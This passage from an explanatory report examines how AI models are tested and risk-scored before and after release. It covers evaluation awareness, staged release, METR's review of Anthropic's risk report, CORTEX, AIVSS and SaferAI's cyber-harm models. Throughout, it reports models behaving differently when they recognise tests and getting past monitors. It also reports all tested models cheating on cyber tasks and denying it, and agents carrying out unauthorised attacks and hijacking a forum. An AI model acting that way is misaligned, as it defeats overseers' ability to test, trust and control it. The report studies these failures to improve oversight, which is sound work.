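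The usual remedy is a hidden test set, which the developer keeps out of training and replaces when it leaks. OpenAI's test with newly published browser flaws was similar, since Astra was unlikely to have seen them. But a model can still recognise that it is being tested, even when the questions are new to it. GPT-5.2 recognised two of OpenAI's private test sets as tests about 99% of the time.

### Models that recognise a test

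Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each session as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading it.

| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
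|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |
| Private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the people in charge. The classifying copies relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording. The model could identify nearly every scheming test when asked, but said unprompted that it was being tested in only about a quarter of them (first two columns of figures). A developer running a gate therefore can't assume that a model hasn't noticed a test just because it doesn't mention it.

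Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. OpenAI, in work with Apollo Research, states that awareness has already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour. The size of the effect varies, but the worst case is easy to work out. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise provide any evidence. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 clean tests put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the model recognised 27% of them, about 2,190 count, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 730. If it recognised 99%, only 30 count:

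$$\frac{3}{3{,}000 \times 0.01} = 10\%$$

Training can worsen the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work with OpenAI's o3 model, reports that some alignment training at least doubled this awareness. In a larger training run, it rose from 2% in an early saved version to 20.6% in a late one. A developer that tests only the early version would miss most of that rise.

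By late 2026, the leading developers shared this problem. OpenAI said in December that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, reported more signs of evaluation awareness than before. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

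Test awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that it was a test. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they are better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

Testers have relied on models' written reasoning to notice such things, but that reasoning is becoming a less dependable source. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Recent models also got past monitors more often in some of the institute's tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than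 the institute expected.

Replaying real conversations is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. It cut the share of sessions that GPT-5.2 classified as tests from about 99% to 5.1%, slightly below the share for real use. But it works only for situations that real users have already created, and no company has real conversations in which its model could have taken over a power grid. Testers must invent scenarios for such cases, and making them realistic can be dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it tightened that access after the July incident.

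### Faults that need scale or time

Some faults are too rare for a test to catch but common enough to matter across millions of users. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test that replays a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. Model A, with 10 million requests a day, would produce about one such failure a day.

Long tasks have a similar effect within a single session. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is

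$$1 - 0.9999^{50} \approx 0.5\% \ \text{(50 steps)}, \qquad 1 - 0.9999^{5{,}000} \approx 39\% \ \text{(5,000 steps)}$$

This agent would look safe in a 50-step test. The calculation also assumes that the risk per step stays constant, but at Hugging Face it changed as agents found one another and shared what they had learned. A short test of a single agent could not have shown this. OpenAI's replay would not show it either, because it normally generates only one reply per conversation. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation in its August risk report, warning that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

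Staged exposure limits the damage from faults like these. The developer releases the model to a small share of users, monitors it, and widens access if it finds no problems. At 1% of its normal traffic, Model A receives 100,000 requests a day. A fault that affects 1 reply in 10,000 would appear about 10 times a day, so the developer could find it before exposing the other 99% of users. A fault that affects 1 reply in 10 million would appear on average once every 100 days.

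Early use of a model can provide evidence about whether it is safe. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage. METR found parts of the argument weak, but was more confident in the conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reassuring only about harm that people would notice.

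The GPT-4o update complicates the case for staged releases because OpenAI tried it on a small group first. That trial gave no warning because OpenAI mainly measured whether users liked the update. If OpenAI had kept the update to 1% of users until it had checked a sample of their conversations for sycophancy, the update would have reached about 5 million people a week instead of 500 million.

### Tests that don't draw out the model's ability

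A model can also pass because the testers didn't get its best performance, for example because they gave it too few attempts. A model that breaks into a network in 10% of attempts will score 10% on a gate that measures single-attempt success, but an attacker who can try 20 times without being caught has an 88% chance of getting in.

Time and access also limit what testers can find. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for a quick upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's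 own material, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own.

Cheating makes scores harder still to interpret. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Counting a run with cheating as a success may overstate the skill being tested, while counting it as a failure may hide that the model could also have done the task properly. Someone has to read what the model did and perhaps rerun the task with the shortcut closed.

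Testers who work inside the company can do more of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risk from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, with the companies' participation. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, deep access allows it to put a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed before. This improves what testers can conclude, but it is not yet a measured fall in the number of false passes.

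### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. One of its eight supporting claims was that its models probably have no strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities they could use without being noticed. Anthropic also claimed that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and gave four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic said each reason alone made hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

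Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and each reason divides the odds by three. Four independent reasons reduce the probability to about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption and so amount to one reason, the probability falls only to about 8%. Two of Anthropic's four reasons rely on tests of its models, and a model that recognises tests could undermine both.

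On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

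So METR would have let these models through on what amounts to an inability rule, and that kind of pass stops being valid as models improve. In a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that testers find those skills increasingly difficult to measure. A later model with the same alignment evidence could rightly be blocked.

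Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge that their review was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. But METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, it warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, which had missed some misbehaviour. In May, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research but found that the evidence didn't establish it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to further problems covered in the August report, including training that put the models' written reasoning under pressure from graders. Under such pressure, a model may learn to write reasoning that graders like, which would make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

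When a developer gives evaluators deeper access, the public may see less of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the reasoning.

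### Pressure on the people who decide

Even if all of these tests work, a company under commercial pressure may release the model anyway. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows how easily people can set aside a vague warning when every number supports release. It doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor, though, so it would be unfair to blame that launch on commercial pressure.

Outside testers are a partial remedy, since their employer doesn't lose sales when a model fails. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR, one such tester, is too close to Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

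The October review is some evidence against the charge that METR can't be critical. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove any part, yet the harsh verdict came out with no removals and only minor changes. But the veto supports Gyges's point about authority, because a company that can stop a critical review can make reviewers more cautious about writing one. A stronger arrangement would let the testers publish their verdict without permission, even if the company could still remove trade secrets from the evidence.

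The company can also decide before testing which results will block a release and who may report them, as OpenAI began to do for behaviour after April 2025. Such rules are easier to set for a filter's failure rate than for a tester's unease or an argument about hidden misalignment. Cotra argues that developers and outsiders can't build safety standards on opaque judgement, and wants companies to publish the evidence itself. Publishing it would also make it harder for a company under pressure to rely on the favourable results and omit the others.

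## How is a risk score calculated?

The first step in calculating a risk score is to decide whether to score the model itself, a product built on it, or one agent with particular permissions. These can carry very different risks even when they use the same weights.

Suppose three customers use Model A, and each runs 1,000 sessions a day. An attacker can sometimes take over a session through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. If this works in 1 session in 10,000, each customer has about 36 takeovers a year. The losses depend on what the model can do in each customer's system.

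| Use of Model A | Loss per takeover | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers questions | 5 dollars | About 180 dollars |
| Support agent that can issue refunds | 200 dollars | 7,300 dollars |
| Agent with access to the payroll | 50,000 dollars | 1.8 million dollars |

The developer needs a score for the model when deciding whether to release it. The third customer needs a score for its payroll agent, and a low score for Model A in general would offer little reassurance about that agent. Published methods use different units, so their results are rarely comparable.

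### Weighted composites

A weighted composite rates several aspects of a system, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, developed a detailed one. They sorted more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, into 29 groups of weaknesses. They then scored each group in five layers:

1. The group receives a likelihood $L$ from 0 to 5, based mainly on how often it appears in the database, and an impact $I$ on the same scale. A formula turns these into a severity $U$ between 0 and 1.
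2. Two ratings describe the setting. $C$ is higher for sensitive uses, such as those involving patients or children, and $G$ is higher where regulation or formal oversight is stricter.
3. $T$ rates technical exposure, such as public interfaces and unstable behaviour.
4. $E$ rates how widely people can reach the system, and $R$ rates the risk left after safeguards.
5. A computer varies all the inputs at random, thousands of times, and records how far the score moves.

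With the default settings, the formulas are

$$U = 1 - e^{-3 \times \frac{L}{5} \times \frac{I}{5}}$$

$$\text{Score} = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R$$

Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so $U$ is about 0.91. Muhammad and colleagues also suggest ratings for the other five terms for common types of system. The table applies these ratings to prompt injection in three systems that could all use the same model weights.

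| System | Contribution of severity | Contribution of the other five ratings | Score | CORTEX category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.68 | Moderate |
| General-purpose chatbot | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.76 | High |
| Diagnostic assistant in healthcare | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.88 | Critical |

The same weakness should matter more in a hospital than in a laboratory, but the other five ratings make up so much of the score that the severity of the weakness has limited effect. In the general-purpose chatbot, a weakness with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.44, and the worst possible one, with 5 for both likelihood and impact, scores 0.77. The "Critical" category starts at 0.85, so no weakness in that chatbot can reach it.

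The severity formula adds to the problem. Muhammad and colleagues want it to give extra weight to the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact, but the curve flattens towards the top. $U$ rises by 0.25 when their product goes from 5 to 10, but by only 0.04 when it goes from 20 to 25.

The governance rating can also penalise a company for improving its governance. A company whose AI management has passed an external audit gets a higher $G$ than one that has only documented its procedures, and a higher $G$ means a higher risk score. Raising $G$ from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only about 0.02 to the score.

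CORTEX is also poor at scoring dangers that haven't happened yet. It gave a likelihood of zero to two groups of weaknesses, one with two recorded incidents and the other with three. An unprecedented catastrophe would therefore score low on likelihood, however plausible it was. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents are underreported in the databases and that the impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgement.

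#### OWASP's system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to score flaws in AI agents. It extends the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores ordinary software flaws. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's existing base score with an Agentic AI Risk Score.

The second score covers what an agent could do with the flaw. Lakera's *Why we need OWASP’s AIVSS* describes it as a measure of how autonomy, memory and contact with other agents amplify the damage. AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* lists factors such as whether the flaw appears inconsistently, which makes it hard to detect, and whether a compromised agent can rewrite its own instructions or memory. The same prompt-injection flaw could therefore score higher in the payroll agent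 than in the chatbot. OWASP intends the scores to help people decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

Version 0.8 of AIVSS came out for community review in March 2026. Its method suits security teams, who already track software flaws by severity score, but it is less suited to harm that occurs when software works as designed. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, did not come from a faulty line of code that a security team could have rated.

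A risk score depends heavily on how its ratings are combined. Starlog describes an earlier version that multiplied nine AI-specific ratings together, with values such as 0.2 for a minimal problem and 0.9 for a severe one. If all nine ratings are 0.9, the product is 0.39. If one drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.09, even though the other eight problems are still severe.

#### When an average hides a danger

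Adding can hide a danger too. Suppose a company rates a model from 1 to 10 on four dangers and gives it 2 for privacy, 2 for bias, 2 for fraud and 10 for cyberattacks. With equal weights, the score is

$$\frac{2 + 2 + 2 + 10}{4} = 4$$

The model gets a mild-sounding 4 even though its cyberattack risk is as high as the scale allows. If the company adds five more categories and the model scores 2 in each, the average drops to 2.9, but the model is no safer. To raise the original score to 7 by changing the weights, the company would have to give cyberattacks a weight of 62.5%, and the score would then reflect little else.

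A better remedy is to set a separate limit for each danger and let any breach override the average. Openlayer, which sells software for evaluating and monitoring AI systems, recommends a version of this. Its customers rate each dimension from 1 to 10 and set a minimum for each, and the software blocks a system that falls below any minimum, whatever its total. This is the single-failure rule for gates. Once a company adopts it, the average is useful mainly for deciding which permitted systems to examine first.

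#### Commercial scores

Openlayer is one of several companies that sell AI risk scoring. Its software rates impact, severity of failure, regulatory exposure and how well the customer can observe the system, and can stop a deployment based on these ratings. Openlayer presents numerical scores as a replacement for the coloured charts many companies use, because managers can compare and track numbers. Spektion emphasises how software behaves while running, and aims to detect weaknesses before they appear in public lists of known flaws.

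Continuous monitoring is an advantage over a form that someone fills in once a year. But none of these vendors is known to have published a test of whether the systems it scored as risky later caused more harm than the others. Without such a test, a customer can check that a score changes when the system changes, but can't tell whether the score measures risk.

Openlayer also says that the EU's AI Act and the American NIST AI Risk Management Framework require structured scoring for compliance. According to Muhammad and colleagues, however, the Act sorts uses into broad categories of risk, and the NIST framework is voluntary and contains no scoring method. A company considering a scoring product only to comply with the law should first check whether the law requires one.

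### Capability and safety indices

An index of capability and safety rates the model itself, with tests that anyone can repeat on other models. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs one called the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it covers models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

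Each model's Capability Score comes from tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as exploiting software flaws. Its Safety Score comes from tests of how often it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or answers honestly. A Risk Index for each area reflects both scores, so a very capable model can still have a low index if its safeguards perform well in these tests.

Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index recorded so far had risen over the previous year in all four areas.

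| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures are a running maximum, set by the worst model to date, so they can rise but never fall, even if most models become safer. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early in three of the areas and then declined, while those for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. A 50% rise in the index doesn't mean 50% more expected harm, because the index has no unit such as dollars or deaths.

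Separate scores for capability and safety are more informative than a single combined score. Reasoning models, for example, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. In one biological test, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. A developer can act on that result by training its model to refuse more of these requests.

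Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which picks out worrying models without deciding how much safety makes up for a given amount of capability. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model X scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, Y scores 70 and 75, and Z scores 60 and 40. X is more capable and less safe than Y, so Y is off the frontier. X and Z are both on it, because X is more capable but Z is less safe. The method doesn't rank X against Z, and doing so with a single score would require choosing how to weight capability and safety.

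The index also depends on how hard testers try to get good results from a model. Concordia tested several models, including a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench and reported a top score of 40. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the same puzzles. Concordia and Anthropic probably gave the model different tools or a different number of attempts.

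A larger limitation is that each score rates a model with its safeguards in place. Concordia found that models with published weights were generally about as capable and as safe as models that only their developers could run, so the two kinds receive similar scores. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards that the Safety Score measures. The low scores of the GPT and Claude families also apply to models with safeguards in place. Later models from both families were involved in the incidents of July 2026, when testers had switched safeguards off.

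### Probabilistic models

A probabilistic model estimates harm in a real unit. SaferAI, the French non-profit, has built the most detailed ones for AI, starting with a pilot in March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked a single benchmark to a single factor. By December it had a general method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe in six steps:

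1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possible cyberattack scenarios, and SaferAI selected nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using police, government and industry data.
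4. Choose a benchmark that bears on each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly harm.

The core of the calculation is a multiplication:

$$H = N \times a \times p \times D$$

$H$ is the expected harm in a year, $N$ the number of attackers, $a$ the attempts per attacker, $p$ the chance of success and $D$ the damage per success. Suppose 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, which is 200 attacks, and a success costs 2 million dollars. If AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 8%, the expected harm rises by 12 million dollars:

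$$200 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 20 \ \text{million}, \qquad 200 \times 0.08 \times 2 = 32 \ \text{million}$$

An attack usually has several steps, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator privileges and moving to other machines. SaferAI takes these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplies together the chances of success at each one. If each of five steps has a 55% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 5% chance. If an AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 8%, so slight help at every step can raise the harm by more than half.

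Gains in different factors also multiply. If AI increases the number of attacks from 200 to 260 as well, the yearly harm becomes 41.6 million dollars, an increase of 21.6 million. More attacks alone would have added 6 million, and the higher success rate alone 12 million. To split the increase between the two factors, SaferAI compares the logarithms of their gains. The number of attacks grew by a factor of 1.3 and the success rate by a factor of 1.6, so about 36% of the increase is attributed to more attacks and 64% to the higher success rate.

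#### Who made the estimates

SaferAI used two benchmarks for its cyber models, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. No existing data connect a score on either benchmark to the number of successful crimes, so experts estimate the connection.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each factor and level of AI ability, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert gave up to 50 sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop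 and estimated again.

According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the work, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with other experts' and preserves the disagreement between experts in the spread of the results.

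#### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about targets. The estimates were significantly higher for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No AI could do this in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that it nearly can, so SaferAI will need harder benchmarks.

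In the small-business scenario, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining extra privileges than at moving between machines, but the reverse was true with the AI of late 2025. A company could use that result to decide where to spend its security budget even if it distrusted the dollar total.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. Claude judged that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and it also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The second reason is an artefact of the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the mean from the lowest value $a$, the likeliest value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

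$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A damage estimate with a range of $1 million to $9 million and a most likely value of $2 million has a mean of $3 million. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely damage to $2.2 million but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $3 million, the mean drops to about $2.2 million. The expected harm then falls by about a quarter, even though the estimator thinks AI makes attacks worse.

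The results also depended on who made the estimates. In the one scenario that both human experts and Claude assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied, the two estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts were right, the eight scenarios that relied on Claude may understate the danger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

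SaferAI's figure is the harm added if every attacker in the scenario uses an AI of a given ability without restrictions, not the harm added by one company's model. If attackers can already use an equally good rival model, releasing Model A may add much less than 12 million dollars. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the figure by the chance that attackers get past a model's safeguards, which would connect the score to the tests at the gate. If that chance were 10%, the 12 million would fall to 1.2 million.

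#### Small questions or one big one?

Some critics doubt that splitting the problem into steps helps. In a discussion of SaferAI's summary, one argued that experts would do better if they were given a description of the model and asked to estimate the yearly damage directly. An expert answering that question can allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, because SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and keep defences fixed. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence.

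SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. It cited older research that favours splitting broad questions into narrow ones, but acknowledged that it had not compared the two approaches for AI. The critic answered that if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, the disagreement has only moved into the organisers' choice of risk model.

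*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, took the direct approach. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. GovAI asked experts what would happen if AI able to produce one became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing 10 billion dollars of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of the year's total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help. Estimates like these could support a decision to test for the ability, but they don't show which step of an attack to block. SaferAI hopes to use both methods and correct the detailed models against the broad estimates.

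### Pairing danger with protection

A developer can also use these estimates without relying on a single total. In 2025, Campos and colleagues proposed that developers pair each risk indicator with a control indicator. The risk indicator measures danger, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can complete, and the control indicator measures protection, such as the share of attack requests its safeguards stop. As the risk indicator rises, the control indicator has to reach a higher level, which the developer states in advance.

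The developer can derive these levels the same way as Model A's pass mark, using 365,000 attack requests a year and a maximum 1 in 100 chance of a major attack each year. For each of three levels of ability, experts estimate how likely a successful answer is to lead to such an attack.

| Hacking tasks completed | Chance that a successful answer leads to a major attack | Attack requests that safeguards must stop |
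|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 97.3% |
| 20% to 50% | 1 in 500,000 | 98.6% |
| Over 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% |

If an update raises the share of tasks Model A can complete from 15% to 30%, safeguards that stop 98% of requests are no longer enough. A weighted composite score might not reflect this, because a good privacy rating could offset the change, and the model would still be below a single capability threshold of 50%.

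The pairs make the safeguards rule specific by giving "strong safeguards" a number for each level of danger. The middle column still comes from expert judgement, and an error there makes every required level wrong. The pairs also assume that better safeguards can always compensate for greater danger. If the highest level of ability needed safeguards that no one knew how to build, the developer would have to stop, and it should write that into the table before a model reaches that level.

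### Can the arithmetic be trusted?

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised a common way of calculating risk, in which people rank likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the ranks. A rank only gives an order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

CORTEX multiplies a risk's likelihood rank by its impact rank. The incident database contains 12 cases in which someone copied or extracted a model, and 12 in which training taught a model the wrong goal. CORTEX gives the first group a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, for a product of 6, and the second a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, for a product of 5. Copying or extracting a model therefore gets the higher score, although the two kinds of incident are equally common in the database and the impact of a wrong goal is two ranks worse. Adjustments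 from other databases may explain the different likelihoods.

Even if the ranks are right, the order of the two products depends on which numbers label the ranks. If each rank stood for twice as much as the one below, the five labels would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The products would be $2 \times 4 = 8$ for copying and $1 \times 16 = 16$ for the wrong goal, which reverses the order. SaferAI's multiplication doesn't have this problem because attacks per year, probabilities and dollars are real quantities, though the estimates of them may be wrong.

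Weights are open to a similar objection, because changing them can reverse the ranking of two systems even if the systems stay the same. An early draft in the code repository *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS* gave 25% to ordinary security ratings, 45% to AI-specific ones and 30% to impact. Suppose one system scores 8, 4 and 6 on these, and another scores 4, 8 and 5. With the draft's weights, the second system's risk score is higher, at 6.1 against 5.6. With equal weights, the first system's is higher, at 6.0 against 5.7.

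Layers of weights can make it hard to notice how much each item counts toward a score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) grades companies' safety practices using nested percentages. Stating a fully numerical risk tolerance counts for a third of 80% of 35% of 25%, or about 2.3% of the total. Someone who thinks every other safety decision depends on that tolerance would give it far more weight.

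The third complaint is that the scores are falsely precise. For discrimination by AI systems, CORTEX reports a median score of 0.7690, and 90% of its simulated scores are below 0.7834. The range is narrow because the simulation varies each input only slightly, by about 10% for likelihood and impact. The simulation doesn't account for the possibility that the weights are wrong or that the database misses most incidents. The tenfold gap between SaferAI's human and AI estimators gives a better idea of how uncertain these estimates are.

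Defenders of scoring reply that unstated judgement has the same faults, but they are harder to see. A committee that calls a model "medium risk" has also combined likelihood with impact and given some dangers more weight than others. SaferAI's summary cites nuclear power, where safety arguments were once based on the belief that physical barriers would contain any accident. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of accident probabilities. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for some of the findings. But the study had found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident that year began with such minor events.

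This is a good reason to publish a calculation, but a weaker reason to let the result decide whether an AI model passes a checkpoint. An estimate can draw attention to a neglected danger even if it is rejected, but an action level only works if the number is roughly right. SaferAI has not yet compared its risk models with records of real attacks. Until it does, a developer could reasonably use them to choose which safeguards to strengthen first, but shouldn't release an AI model just because the estimated harm falls slightly below a limit.

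## How should a score change after release, and what should a rise trigger?

Once a model is in use, its developer has to decide which events should change its risk score and by how much, and what actions a rise should require.

### Signals and their blind spots

Six kinds of evidence should move the score. The delays in this table are rough.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
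| Confirmed incidents | Weeks to months | Harm that nobody notices or traces to the model |
| Misuse reports | Days to weeks | Misuse with no witness except the person responsible |
| New ways around safeguards | Hours, if a friendly tester finds them | Methods that attackers keep to themselves |
| New tools | None, if the developer adds them | Tools that customers connect without telling the developer |
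| Growth in users | Almost none | Who the new users are and what they want |
| Fresh test results | Days to weeks | Situations outside the test, and models that recognise it |

Confirmed incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but they can take months to surface. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported on 16 September, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that OpenAI had disclosed six cases. A month later it disclosed four more. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI rated two of the four critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. A score calculated from public incidents in July would have left out nearly all of these.

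Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes one that Reuters revealed, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki forum. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a 1 October Reuters report that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That far exceeds the number of published cases, perhaps because one case can affect many organisations. A score needs a fixed rule for what counts as one incident.

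New tests can reveal risks that earlier tests missed. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victims rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own earlier honeypot tests, Astra had never attacked the planted targets. Both results can be right because the situations differed, but a risk score still based on OpenAI's result would have been too low.

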